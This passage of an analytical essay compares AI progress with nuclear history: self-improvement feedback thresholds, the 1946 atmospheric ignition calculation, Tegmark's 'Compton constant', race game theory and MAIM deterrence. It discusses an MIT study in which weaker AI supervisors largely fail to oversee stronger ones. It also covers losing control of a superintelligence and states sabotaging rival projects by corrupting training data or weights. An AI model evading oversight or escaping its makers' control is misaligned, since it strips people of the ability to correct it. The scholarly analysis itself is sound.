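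If *r* is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes 71% as long. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within about 3.4 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Such a formula can still accurately describe part of the process before some limit stops it.

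So AI research may have a threshold, as a pile does, and a small change by developers could make a large difference if it crossed that threshold. Above the threshold, the reaction in a pile grows at a steady exponential rate, while AI research would keep getting faster. A chain reaction dies out below *k* = 1, but software keeps improving below *r* = 1, though each doubling takes longer. An *r* below 1 would therefore not make AI safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without an intelligence explosion, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

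Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number that works more like *k*. It compares how much an AI improvement helps later research with how much harder the next improvement becomes. As an invented example, suppose a small gain could make research 10% more productive, but only half of this benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, and the same gain makes further progress 8% harder. The number is then 5 divided by 8, or about 0.6, so the benefit shrinks from one development cycle to the next. If the whole benefit survived, the number would be 10 divided by 8, or 1.25, and the benefit would grow.

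In this model, buying more chips or hiring more people can speed up progress without changing how many further improvements each improvement produces. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that AI has crossed the threshold, and a system could cross it before anyone noticed an acceleration. Burtsev also finds that laboratories can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. If an improvement produces 0.7 further improvements in the laboratory that made it and 0.4 in a rival that copies it, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Two lumps of enriched uranium, each too small to sustain a chain reaction alone, can likewise start one when brought together. A rule that slowed only one company would therefore miss part of the feedback.

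The time developers need to train and test a new model is the closest thing AI has to delayed neutrons. If Burtsev's number is 2 and a new generation of models takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however much research goes on in between. Ord calls the length of this loop the "generation time", a term from nuclear physics and population studies. He shows that progress cannot shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he considers very unlikely. He finds it more plausible that progress will accelerate as machines take over from people, then settle into steady but very fast growth, and finally level off.

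The comparison with delayed neutrons offers limited reassurance, because AI researchers, human or artificial, are trying to make training faster. Fermi, by contrast, could count on the neutron delay because it comes from the physics of the fission fragments, and a bigger reaction does not shorten it.

### Does the feedback sustain itself yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether AI has already passed the threshold where it could keep accelerating its own progress with no further growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. Unlike the usual model, theirs does not assume that AI already does all the research. They reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because even fully automated research could slow down if ideas became harder to find or another input ran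 short.

Their estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They infer from the historical relationship between scores and compute that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts the return to research, their model's closest equivalent to *r*, at about 1. If each extra point on the index made research 15% more productive, 0.065 points would make it about 1% more productive. That would produce another 1% gain in efficiency, so the loop would just sustain itself.

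Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about that rate. For the pile, this would be like a *k* of nearly 0.6. The researchers think the engineers probably exaggerated, which would make the true figure even lower, but they also think the benefit per point has been rising. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but could become so in the near future.

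They acknowledge that the conclusion is fragile. They list another estimate in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough to cross it. If efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5, as another study suggests for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Reasonable choices of data therefore put AI on either side of the threshold, whereas physicists knew *k* for the Chicago pile to within a fraction of a percent.

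AI companies publish other signs that the feedback is getting stronger. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When it compared its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a research project, models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

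None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. More code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and a hundredfold rise can start from almost nothing. Engineers reported the fourfold gain in their own work, while a survey of technical workers by METR, where Cunningham works, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People may also misjudge their own productivity. A METR experiment in 2025 found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems that take a person 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

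Even a real acceleration could run into a bottleneck. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45%, and even reducing its compute to zero would cut the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues expect effects like this to produce "growth spurts" that stall when the slower process dominates.

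Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate cited in the paper, only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other preparatory work. Nobody has established to what extent extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Some past software improvements also work best in very large models, so automated researchers might invent methods that help only after someone builds more data centres. Opposition to those data centres could then slow progress.

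But AI might also help to remove some bottlenecks. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a further loop that could sustain acceleration, but their 9% estimate leaves it out. They also separate narrow abilities, such as speeding up a training program, from the broader ones that matter to the economy. Progress in narrow abilities could run away while AI improved much more slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

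Fermi could predict the threshold before reaching it because he knew how the neutron count should rise as he got closer. AI researchers have no comparable curve. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens beyond that range. A measured return above the threshold is still some evidence for an explosion, and one below it is some evidence against.

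*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* uses this ignorance to argue for stopping. In its imagined dialogue about people stacking uranium without understanding it, one speaker sees no need to worry while scientists disagree about where the danger begins, and the other replies that their disagreement is the reason to stop. The second speaker is right that an unknown threshold is more dangerous than a known one. But not knowing where a threshold lies is no evidence that it is close, and models of AI research differ on whether crossing it would lead to a lasting explosion or only a spurt.

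### Teller's question about the air

The Manhattan Project also had to consider a runaway process that might have killed everyone. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to work out how a bomb might behave. One of them, Edward Teller, calculated that a fission explosion might be hot enough to make nuclei in the air fuse. Nitrogen makes up most of the atmosphere, and fusing nitrogen nuclei releases energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction could spread around the world.

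Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked Teller's work. According to Nautilus, he found unjustified assumptions and concluded that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. Forty years later he said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute" and would not have bothered with the trip to Michigan. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* notes the irony that Teller, who raised the alarm, went on to help create the hydrogen bomb.

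The fullest surviving calculation dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to that radiation, so most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it.

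The three physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that two nuclei would react whenever they touched with enough energy, and that every reaction would release a very high 17.7 million electronvolts. Even so, the energy losses always exceeded the gains. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating reaction was likely "whatever the temperature" of the air.

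They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the safety factor. It fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees, so even there fusion replaced less than two-thirds of the energy lost. By their figures, heating enough air to that temperature would take the energy of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, even if every nucleus split and all the energy went into the air. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms, of which less than one kilogram underwent fission. In a large volume of hot air, electrons would also lose extra energy to radiation scattering off them, which is known as the Compton effect.

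The 1946 report still left a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it described further work as "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and good experiments were lacking. Teller had told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew. James Conant, a senior science administrator, watched the Trinity test and briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire. The report remained secret until 1973, although Bethe (1946) had discussed the danger publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946 and called the concern "very well taken".

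In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, gave a firmer answer when they concluded that no explosion could ignite the earth's air or oceans. They calculated that the oceans could ignite only if they held about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

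### Compton's number and Tegmark's request

The novelist Pearl Buck published the best-known figure in this story, "three in a million", in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In her account, he would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later writers have often repeated the number as if physicists had worked it out, but it does not come from any of these calculations. The 1946 report gives only a ratio of energies, not a probability, and Bethe's memory of dismissing the idea at once does not fit well with a risk only just below Compton's limit. The number may have been a limit that Compton set for himself, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

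In May 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to follow Compton's example. He wanted them to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence, instead of just saying they felt good about their plans. His own estimate was above 90%. He hoped that agreement on a figure among several companies would create the political will for international safety rules.

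Tegmark based his request on research with students at MIT, who modelled the supervision of a strong AI by a weaker one as a contest between unequal players. They gave the players chess-style ratings and tested the idea in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead, the weaker side succeeded about 52% of the time in the game where it did best and less than 14% of the time in the other three. These results are measurements of real models, but using them to estimate the probability of losing control of the world requires assumptions about how far ahead a superintelligence would be, whether real supervision resembles the games and whether one failure would be fatal.

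Critics of the request object that AI has no equivalent of the atmospheric calculation, and some of the people who fear AI most agree about the state of the science. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes researchers as "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew which processes could add energy to the air and which could remove it. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the most dangerous value physics allowed and check whether the air was still safe. Nobody has a list of all the ways a superintelligence might escape control, or knows the most dangerous possible value for most of them. A company that published a figure of 1% would mostly be reporting its own judgement, as would Tegmark with his 90%.

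Even good physics can produce a wrong answer. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected one of its ingredients, lithium-7, to be practically inert, but it reacted, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as they had predicted. When a calculation puts the odds of a catastrophe at three in a million, the chance of a mistake like this one is likely to be much larger. Before the bomb tests of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that to an outsider, the argument for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked exceedingly weak. He feared a public reaction against science if people later learned how thin the evidence had been.

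Companies could more easily publish the measurements needed for a calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to disclose how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances the models produce. Ord suggests requiring them to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Outsiders could use these figures to check whether the feedback is strengthening, without relying on how productive a company's engineers feel, but could not use them to calculate the probability of losing control.

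## Rivalry between states: the Manhattan Project and deterrence

A government that feared a rival was close to building self-improving AI could try to build it first or threaten to sabotage the rival's project. Both strategies have nuclear precedents. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, observes that officials regularly turn to the Manhattan Project, the brief American monopoly on the bomb and Cold War deterrence theory when they try to imagine the arrival of superintelligence. The two strategies conflict, because a state that races to build the AI first becomes a target for any state following the second strategy.

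### Calls for a second Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays promoted a national AI project before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. On 19 November 2024, the commission published 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, the first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence.

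The Trump administration took up the name more readily than the plan. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" during a visit to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the first project had enriched its uranium. His department also posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's, and directed the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data to train AI models and agents that would speed up research. This aim was much narrower than the commission's, since the order did not set out to build AGI and left frontier models to the companies that make them.

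Public figures continued to talk about winning the AI race in 2026. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, calling in August for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". It also quotes Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which the *New York Times* reported in September.

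Few people who invoke the Manhattan Project explain what a new one would involve. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) suggest three defining features: the US government would start the project, it would bring together the private sector's AI resources, and its spending on compute would reach a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak.

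### What the original cost and who owned it

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* converts the bomb project's $2.2 billion cost to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Ars Technica's *Trump's Golden Dome will cost 10 to 100 times more than the Manhattan Project* (2025) gives $35 billion in recent prices. Both figures adjust only for inflation. The American economy has grown so much since the 1940s that $35 billion would be a far smaller burden today.

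A share of gross domestic product (GDP) measures the burden better. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) counts $1.83 billion spent up to August 1945, about 0.75% of one year's GDP. Spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP in 1944. The Congressional Research Service gives the same peak share but dates it to 1946, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's finding that 51% of the money was spent in 1944. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion in 2025. By the same conversion, the whole project's 0.75% would be about $230 billion.

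American companies were already on course to spend that much on AI every year, without a war or a government order. Berg and Ho projected from the chip maker Nvidia's sales that new AI hardware in the United States would cost an average of around $230 billion a year. Relative to the size of the economy, that equals the cost of a Manhattan Project every year. The original project was cheap by wartime standards. Ord calculates that it cost as much as nine days of American military spending.

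A government could therefore change the pace of AI more by pooling chips than by finding money. Berg and Ho estimate that putting the country's AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring larger training runs forward by about a year. They think such a project could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, if government backing secured enough electricity. Its computers would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They warn that developers need time for smaller experiments before a run of this size, and that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips.

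The AI build-out differs from the Manhattan Project more in ownership and purpose than in cost. The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison in 2009 for members of Congress who wanted a Manhattan Project for energy, and it doubted that the precedent would fit. The government was the only customer for the bomb and everyone on the project shared one goal, whereas energy research had to produce things that private buyers wanted and served several goals that sometimes clashed. The AI build-out looks much more like energy research in both respects. Companies sell AI to businesses and the public. People also disagree about what would count as AGI, so no test could show a government that its project had succeeded, as the Trinity test did for the bomb.

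An AI project would also be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the bomb project or visiting its sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the work. Ord estimates that around 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Most had no idea what they were making. An AI project, however, would need vast data centres that a rival could see from space. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that a large share of the top researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals.

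Ord did not intend his study as a plan for AI. He hoped that new technologies would avoid an arms race like the one that produced the bomb, because they were not weapons and the world was not on the brink of total war.

### The race against a rival who was not racing

Germany had a nuclear programme, but it was never close to a bomb. Ord describes a series of technical errors. German scientists mismeasured graphite, the material that slowed neutrons in Fermi's Chicago pile, and wrongly rejected it. They relied instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They usually arranged their uranium in layers and did not try the more efficient lattice until February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. They also seem never to have considered fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb fizzles.

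The Allies did not know most of this. Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, neither the United States nor Britain made much effort to spy on the programme they feared. Ord finds this puzzling, given the trouble they took to sabotage the heavy water. An article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2022) argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons, but that American scientists were right to press ahead given how little they knew.

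That judgement seems fair, but it means "build it first" made sense only while the Americans could not tell whether Germany was racing, and they could have found out for far less than $2 billion. The equivalent question today is whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to do so, and warned that an American sprint to get there first could provoke it into racing.

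The timing of the spending suggests a second problem, which is that the project continued as its original motive weakened. It began from the fear that Germany would have a bomb during the war, but it spent more than half its money in 1944, when the physicists' fear was already fading, and its workforce peaked that June. Rotblat left, but almost everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place two months after Germany surrendered. An opinion essay on Common Dreams uses this history to argue against an AI project. Ord writes that by the end of the project, the managers were working to a strict timetable because they wanted the bombs ready before the war was over.

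### How the Soviet Union benefited

The Soviet Union, an American ally, did the most to follow the Manhattan Project. Ord writes that its own programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Soviet physicists had concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite or heavy water. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. The physicists reconsidered the problem and found the lattice arrangement almost immediately. Spies also told them about plutonium and its use in a bomb.

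Even the Americans' efforts at secrecy revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists noticed that well-known American physicists had stopped publishing, and guessed why. In August 1945 the US government published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, which was supposed to leave out the most important details. The first version included a sentence about a substance that builds up in reactors and can shut them down. The government removed that sentence from the second version, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed it was missing.

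The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built at all. Before Hiroshima, a government that funded a programme knew it might take decades or fail. The bombing removed that uncertainty, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once. The *Bulletin* article argues that the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly without secrets from the American crash programme.

A working superintelligence would prove to rivals that one could be built, as the American bomb did for the Soviets. The Soviets also had a description of the bomb, but they still had to build reactors and factories. A thief who took a superintelligence's weights would have much more than a description, but would still need enough chips to run the model well, which might preserve part of the leader's advantage. The Soviet case fits Ord's view that rivals would stay close behind, though one case isn't enough to tell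 how close. A leader who shared that view might also feel more pressure to use a lead before losing it.

### The trap

The usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first country to succeed will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that a race would defeat its own purpose.

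A decisive advantage means the winner could attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation. If Chinese or Russian leaders believed an American project was about to achieve this, they might prefer a limited attack on its data centres to permanent helplessness. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid that risk. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but this contradicts the assumption that governments do. The project might stay secret, which is very unlikely for one so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the United States might lose.

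An American project that survived this danger would face two more. An AI powerful enough to defeat another superpower's forces would be a mortal threat to its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman also think it would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control would be hardest. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. They could stage a coup and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect from China.

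Game theory makes the disagreement precise. In the table, each of two states either races or holds back, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first state. The first row comes from Katzke and Futerman. The other two rows are the smallest changes to it that produce two well-known games.

| Game | Both hold back | First state races alone | Rival races alone | Both race | Best choice for the first state |
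|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 12 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Chicken | 10 | 12 | 0 | −10 | Do the opposite of the rival |

In the trust dilemma, neither state wants to race unless it expects the other to. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers make mutual restraint so much better than a race that a modest amount of trust is enough, so inspectors would not need to catch every violation of an agreement.

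The Prisoner's Dilemma changes only one number, making winning alone worth 12 instead of 2. Racing is then better at every value of *p*, even though two states that both race get 1 each when they could have had 10. A government would see the situation this way if it expected to control its AI and did not expect an attack. In Chicken, a race between two states is worse than losing, so a state should race only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will give way. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will never stop. If both sound committed but neither gives way, both get the worst outcome.

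### The rival who may not stop

The standard objection to restraint is that China would carry on. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, supported this by citing Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A company's investment plan is weak evidence of a government's strategy, as the American case shows, but it does mean that others might keep building if only American companies held back.

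Katzke and Futerman show the force of the objection with an example. Suppose the American government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. Suppose it also considers being at China's mercy as bad as extinction. A government concerned only with its own survival will then build the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement both sides could check would lower the 20%, and that if it fell below 10%, the same government would stop.

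Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model the choice between racing and pausing. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. They vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, and how far ahead one state is. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each will pause whatever the other does. If the states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race. Between these extremes, the states face a trust dilemma. In the remaining case, the leader pauses, but the state behind it keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

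Whether the objection holds therefore depends largely on how leaders judge the danger. Roussel and colleagues think leaders' fear is growing, and cite the 2023 statement and opinion polls as evidence. Those sources measure the fears of researchers and the public, who would not make the decision. Trump's remarks in September 2026 suggest that he feared losing more than he feared the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and suggest that officials who think this way might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

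### Presidents, company heads and custody

These models treat each country as a single player, but in the United States private companies decide what to train and when to release it. Gibbons, whose September 2026 article criticises the Manhattan Project comparison, thinks a more useful nuclear parallel here is the American president's power to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic can each release an AI model that others might use to cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack, though neither can kill millions of people in half an hour.

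The president faces more limits on that power than AI executives do. Voters choose him, Congress can impeach him, the Twenty-fifth Amendment allows for his removal, and officers can refuse an illegal order. Gibbons admits that people have reason to doubt how well these safeguards would work. But AI executives answer to investors rather than voters, and she sees few consequences for them when they depart from their companies' stated missions. She wants regulation that covers every company, because she does not think relying on goodwill is a sound policy.

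Gibbons thinks the comparison is weakest on custody. The US military uses "surety" to mean keeping its nuclear weapons safe, secure and under its control at all times. AI companies, by contrast, make money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as they can. Some have held back their most capable models for a time, but Gibbons considers this modest. She cites the Hugging Face break-in as a failure of containment. She argues that if AI is as dangerous as some experts believe, it needs the same surety as a warhead, though she doubts anyone can achieve this.

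Gibbons introduces her criticism of the Manhattan Project framing with Einstein, who late in life called signing the letter to Roosevelt his greatest regret. More broadly, she wants the government to have time to deal with the dangers of AI, and a race would take that time away.

A state project would address some of her concerns and make others worse. It would put elected officials in charge of the most powerful models and end the commercial pressure to distribute them. But it would also create the concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear, and it would look much more threatening to Beijing than competing companies do. The government would not necessarily be more careful, either. Gibbons describes how Anthropic lost a contract with the Department of Defense because it would not compromise on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a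 supply chain risk, a designation the courts found unlawful.

### What nuclear deterrence needs

The second strategic lesson comes from the years after the Soviet Union also built the bomb. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither side can strike first without being destroyed in return. MAD depends on several conditions that took decades to establish.

For deterrence to work, each side needs weapons that can survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines, so that it can always retaliate. Each must be able to tell who attacked it, or it cannot threaten the right country. Both must know how much they would lose, and after Hiroshima no government could seriously doubt what a nuclear weapon does to a city. The trigger for retaliation is also clear, because a state has either launched its missiles or not.

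The superpowers worked to protect these conditions. In 1972 they signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles, because a country that could shoot down its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first. In 1990 they agreed to prioritise weapons that could survive an attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would threaten this arrangement if it could find hidden submarines or build a defence that no missile could penetrate. The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, doubts it could, because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome states' countermeasures.

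### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, the director of the Center that published the 2023 statement, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. They propose a kind of deterrence, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), that would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. They think it already describes the situation among the great powers.

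The process would begin when one state tried to gain a lasting lead by handing AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research at 100 times human speed. Rivals would learn of the project through spying. They would expect the state either to lose control of its AI and endanger everyone or to keep control and dominate everyone else, and they would find both outcomes intolerable.

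Rival states would then try to disable the project, starting with the least violent means. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data or the model weights so that the finished system performed badly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment machines. If covert methods failed, the rivals could launch an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. After that, they could bomb the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected this response would see no point in making the attempt, and the result would be a stalemate.

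A government might try to protect its data centres by burying them, but rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying a data centre would also make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They therefore expect large AI projects to remain vulnerable, and they want states to agree not to fortify them. Both forms of deterrence require governments to accept some vulnerability, to retaliation after an attack in the case of MAD and to sabotage of an AI project before it has harmed anyone in the case of MAIM.

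Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think China would not wait for it to finish, but they have less faith in agreements. Armed forces want the most dangerous abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

### When a state would attack

A simple condition shows what MAIM requires. Let *q* be the chance that a rival gains decisive power from its project, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the expected loss from attacking the project, including from retaliation. If the attack is sure to work, a state should attack when *q* × *L* is greater than *C*.

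Suppose *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 80, in any units. If *q* is 5%, the expected loss is 50, so the state holds back. If *q* is 10%, the expected loss is 100, so the state attacks. The threshold is *C* divided by *L*, or 8%. A change of a few percentage points in *q*, which nobody knows how to measure, can therefore determine whether the state tolerates a project or attacks it.

A spy can count missiles or photograph a data centre, but a better training method may leave no outward sign. If a breakthrough raised the true chance from 5% to 10% and the rival did not notice, it would not attack, and deterrence would fail. Ignorance can also cause an attack on a low-risk project. If a rival thought the chance was equally likely to be 2% or 18%, it would act on the average of 10% and attack, even if the true figure were 2%.

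Rendall and colleagues add that the available tests of AI are imprecise, so two governments may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Leaders might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and would then have no reason to attack a rival's project or to expect an attack on their own.

As a remedy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that rivals can distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs chatbots. To protect secrets, an AI system might inspect the code and report only whether the project was within agreed limits. Inspections would help in the 2% case. They would be less useful against a state that had made a real breakthrough, because that state would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out. A refusal could itself be a warning, though a state might also turn inspectors away to protect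 ordinary military secrets.

**Unclear red lines.** The would-be leader has to guess its rival's limit. If it thinks the rival would lose 120 by attacking, when the true figure is 80, it will put the limit at 12% and feel safe at 9%, which is already too far. With several rivals, it has to stay within the lowest of their limits. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related point that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position, while the strategic value of AI increases by degrees.

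The proposed remedy is to make the limits and the stages of escalation clear in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues identify fully autonomous AI research as the dangerous step and distinguish it from today's research, in which people use AI as an assistant. The distinction is useful but hard to apply, since companies hand work over to AI one task at a time. Cunningham and colleagues could not say with confidence whether the feedback was self-sustaining, even though they had far more data than a foreign government usually would.

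Covert sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because it works best when the victim does not recognise it. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in training runs being unpredictable and often going wrong anyway, because this hides an attack and limits the diplomatic damage. But a government that blames a software fault has not learned that its rival will stop it. It might also mistake a real fault for an attack and retaliate. Under MAD, by contrast, a state wants its enemy to know where the retaliation came from.

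**Pre-emption.** A state may attack while the present danger is still below its limit if it expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose the rival with a *q* of 5% has begun an underground data centre. Next year its chance of success will be 15%, and attacking it will mean a loss of 200. If the other state waits, it will have to choose between an expected loss of 150 and an attack at a loss of 200. It does better to attack now at a loss of 80, though the current project alone would not justify it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem when they warn that even rumours of fortification could cause alarm, so they want states to rule out fortification formally.

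*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, identifies a different source of instability. If companies made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes. In the example, if a missile strike meant a loss of 400 rather than 80, the limit would rise from 8% to 40%. A state would then tolerate a much more dangerous project and, at a late stage, have only a very violent way to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to develop better cyberattacks so that they never face this choice. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

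The condition also assumes that an attack will succeed. If sabotage works only half the time, the limit doubles from 8% to 16%. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme, and a successful attack might only delay it.

### What states have done before

States have tried several times to stop a rival's nuclear programme by force, and these attempts give MAIM mixed support. The Allies sabotaged Germany's heavy water supply during the Second World War. Stuxnet damaged Iran's enrichment plant in peacetime, and Israel and the United States later bombed Iranian nuclear sites. None of the targets had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

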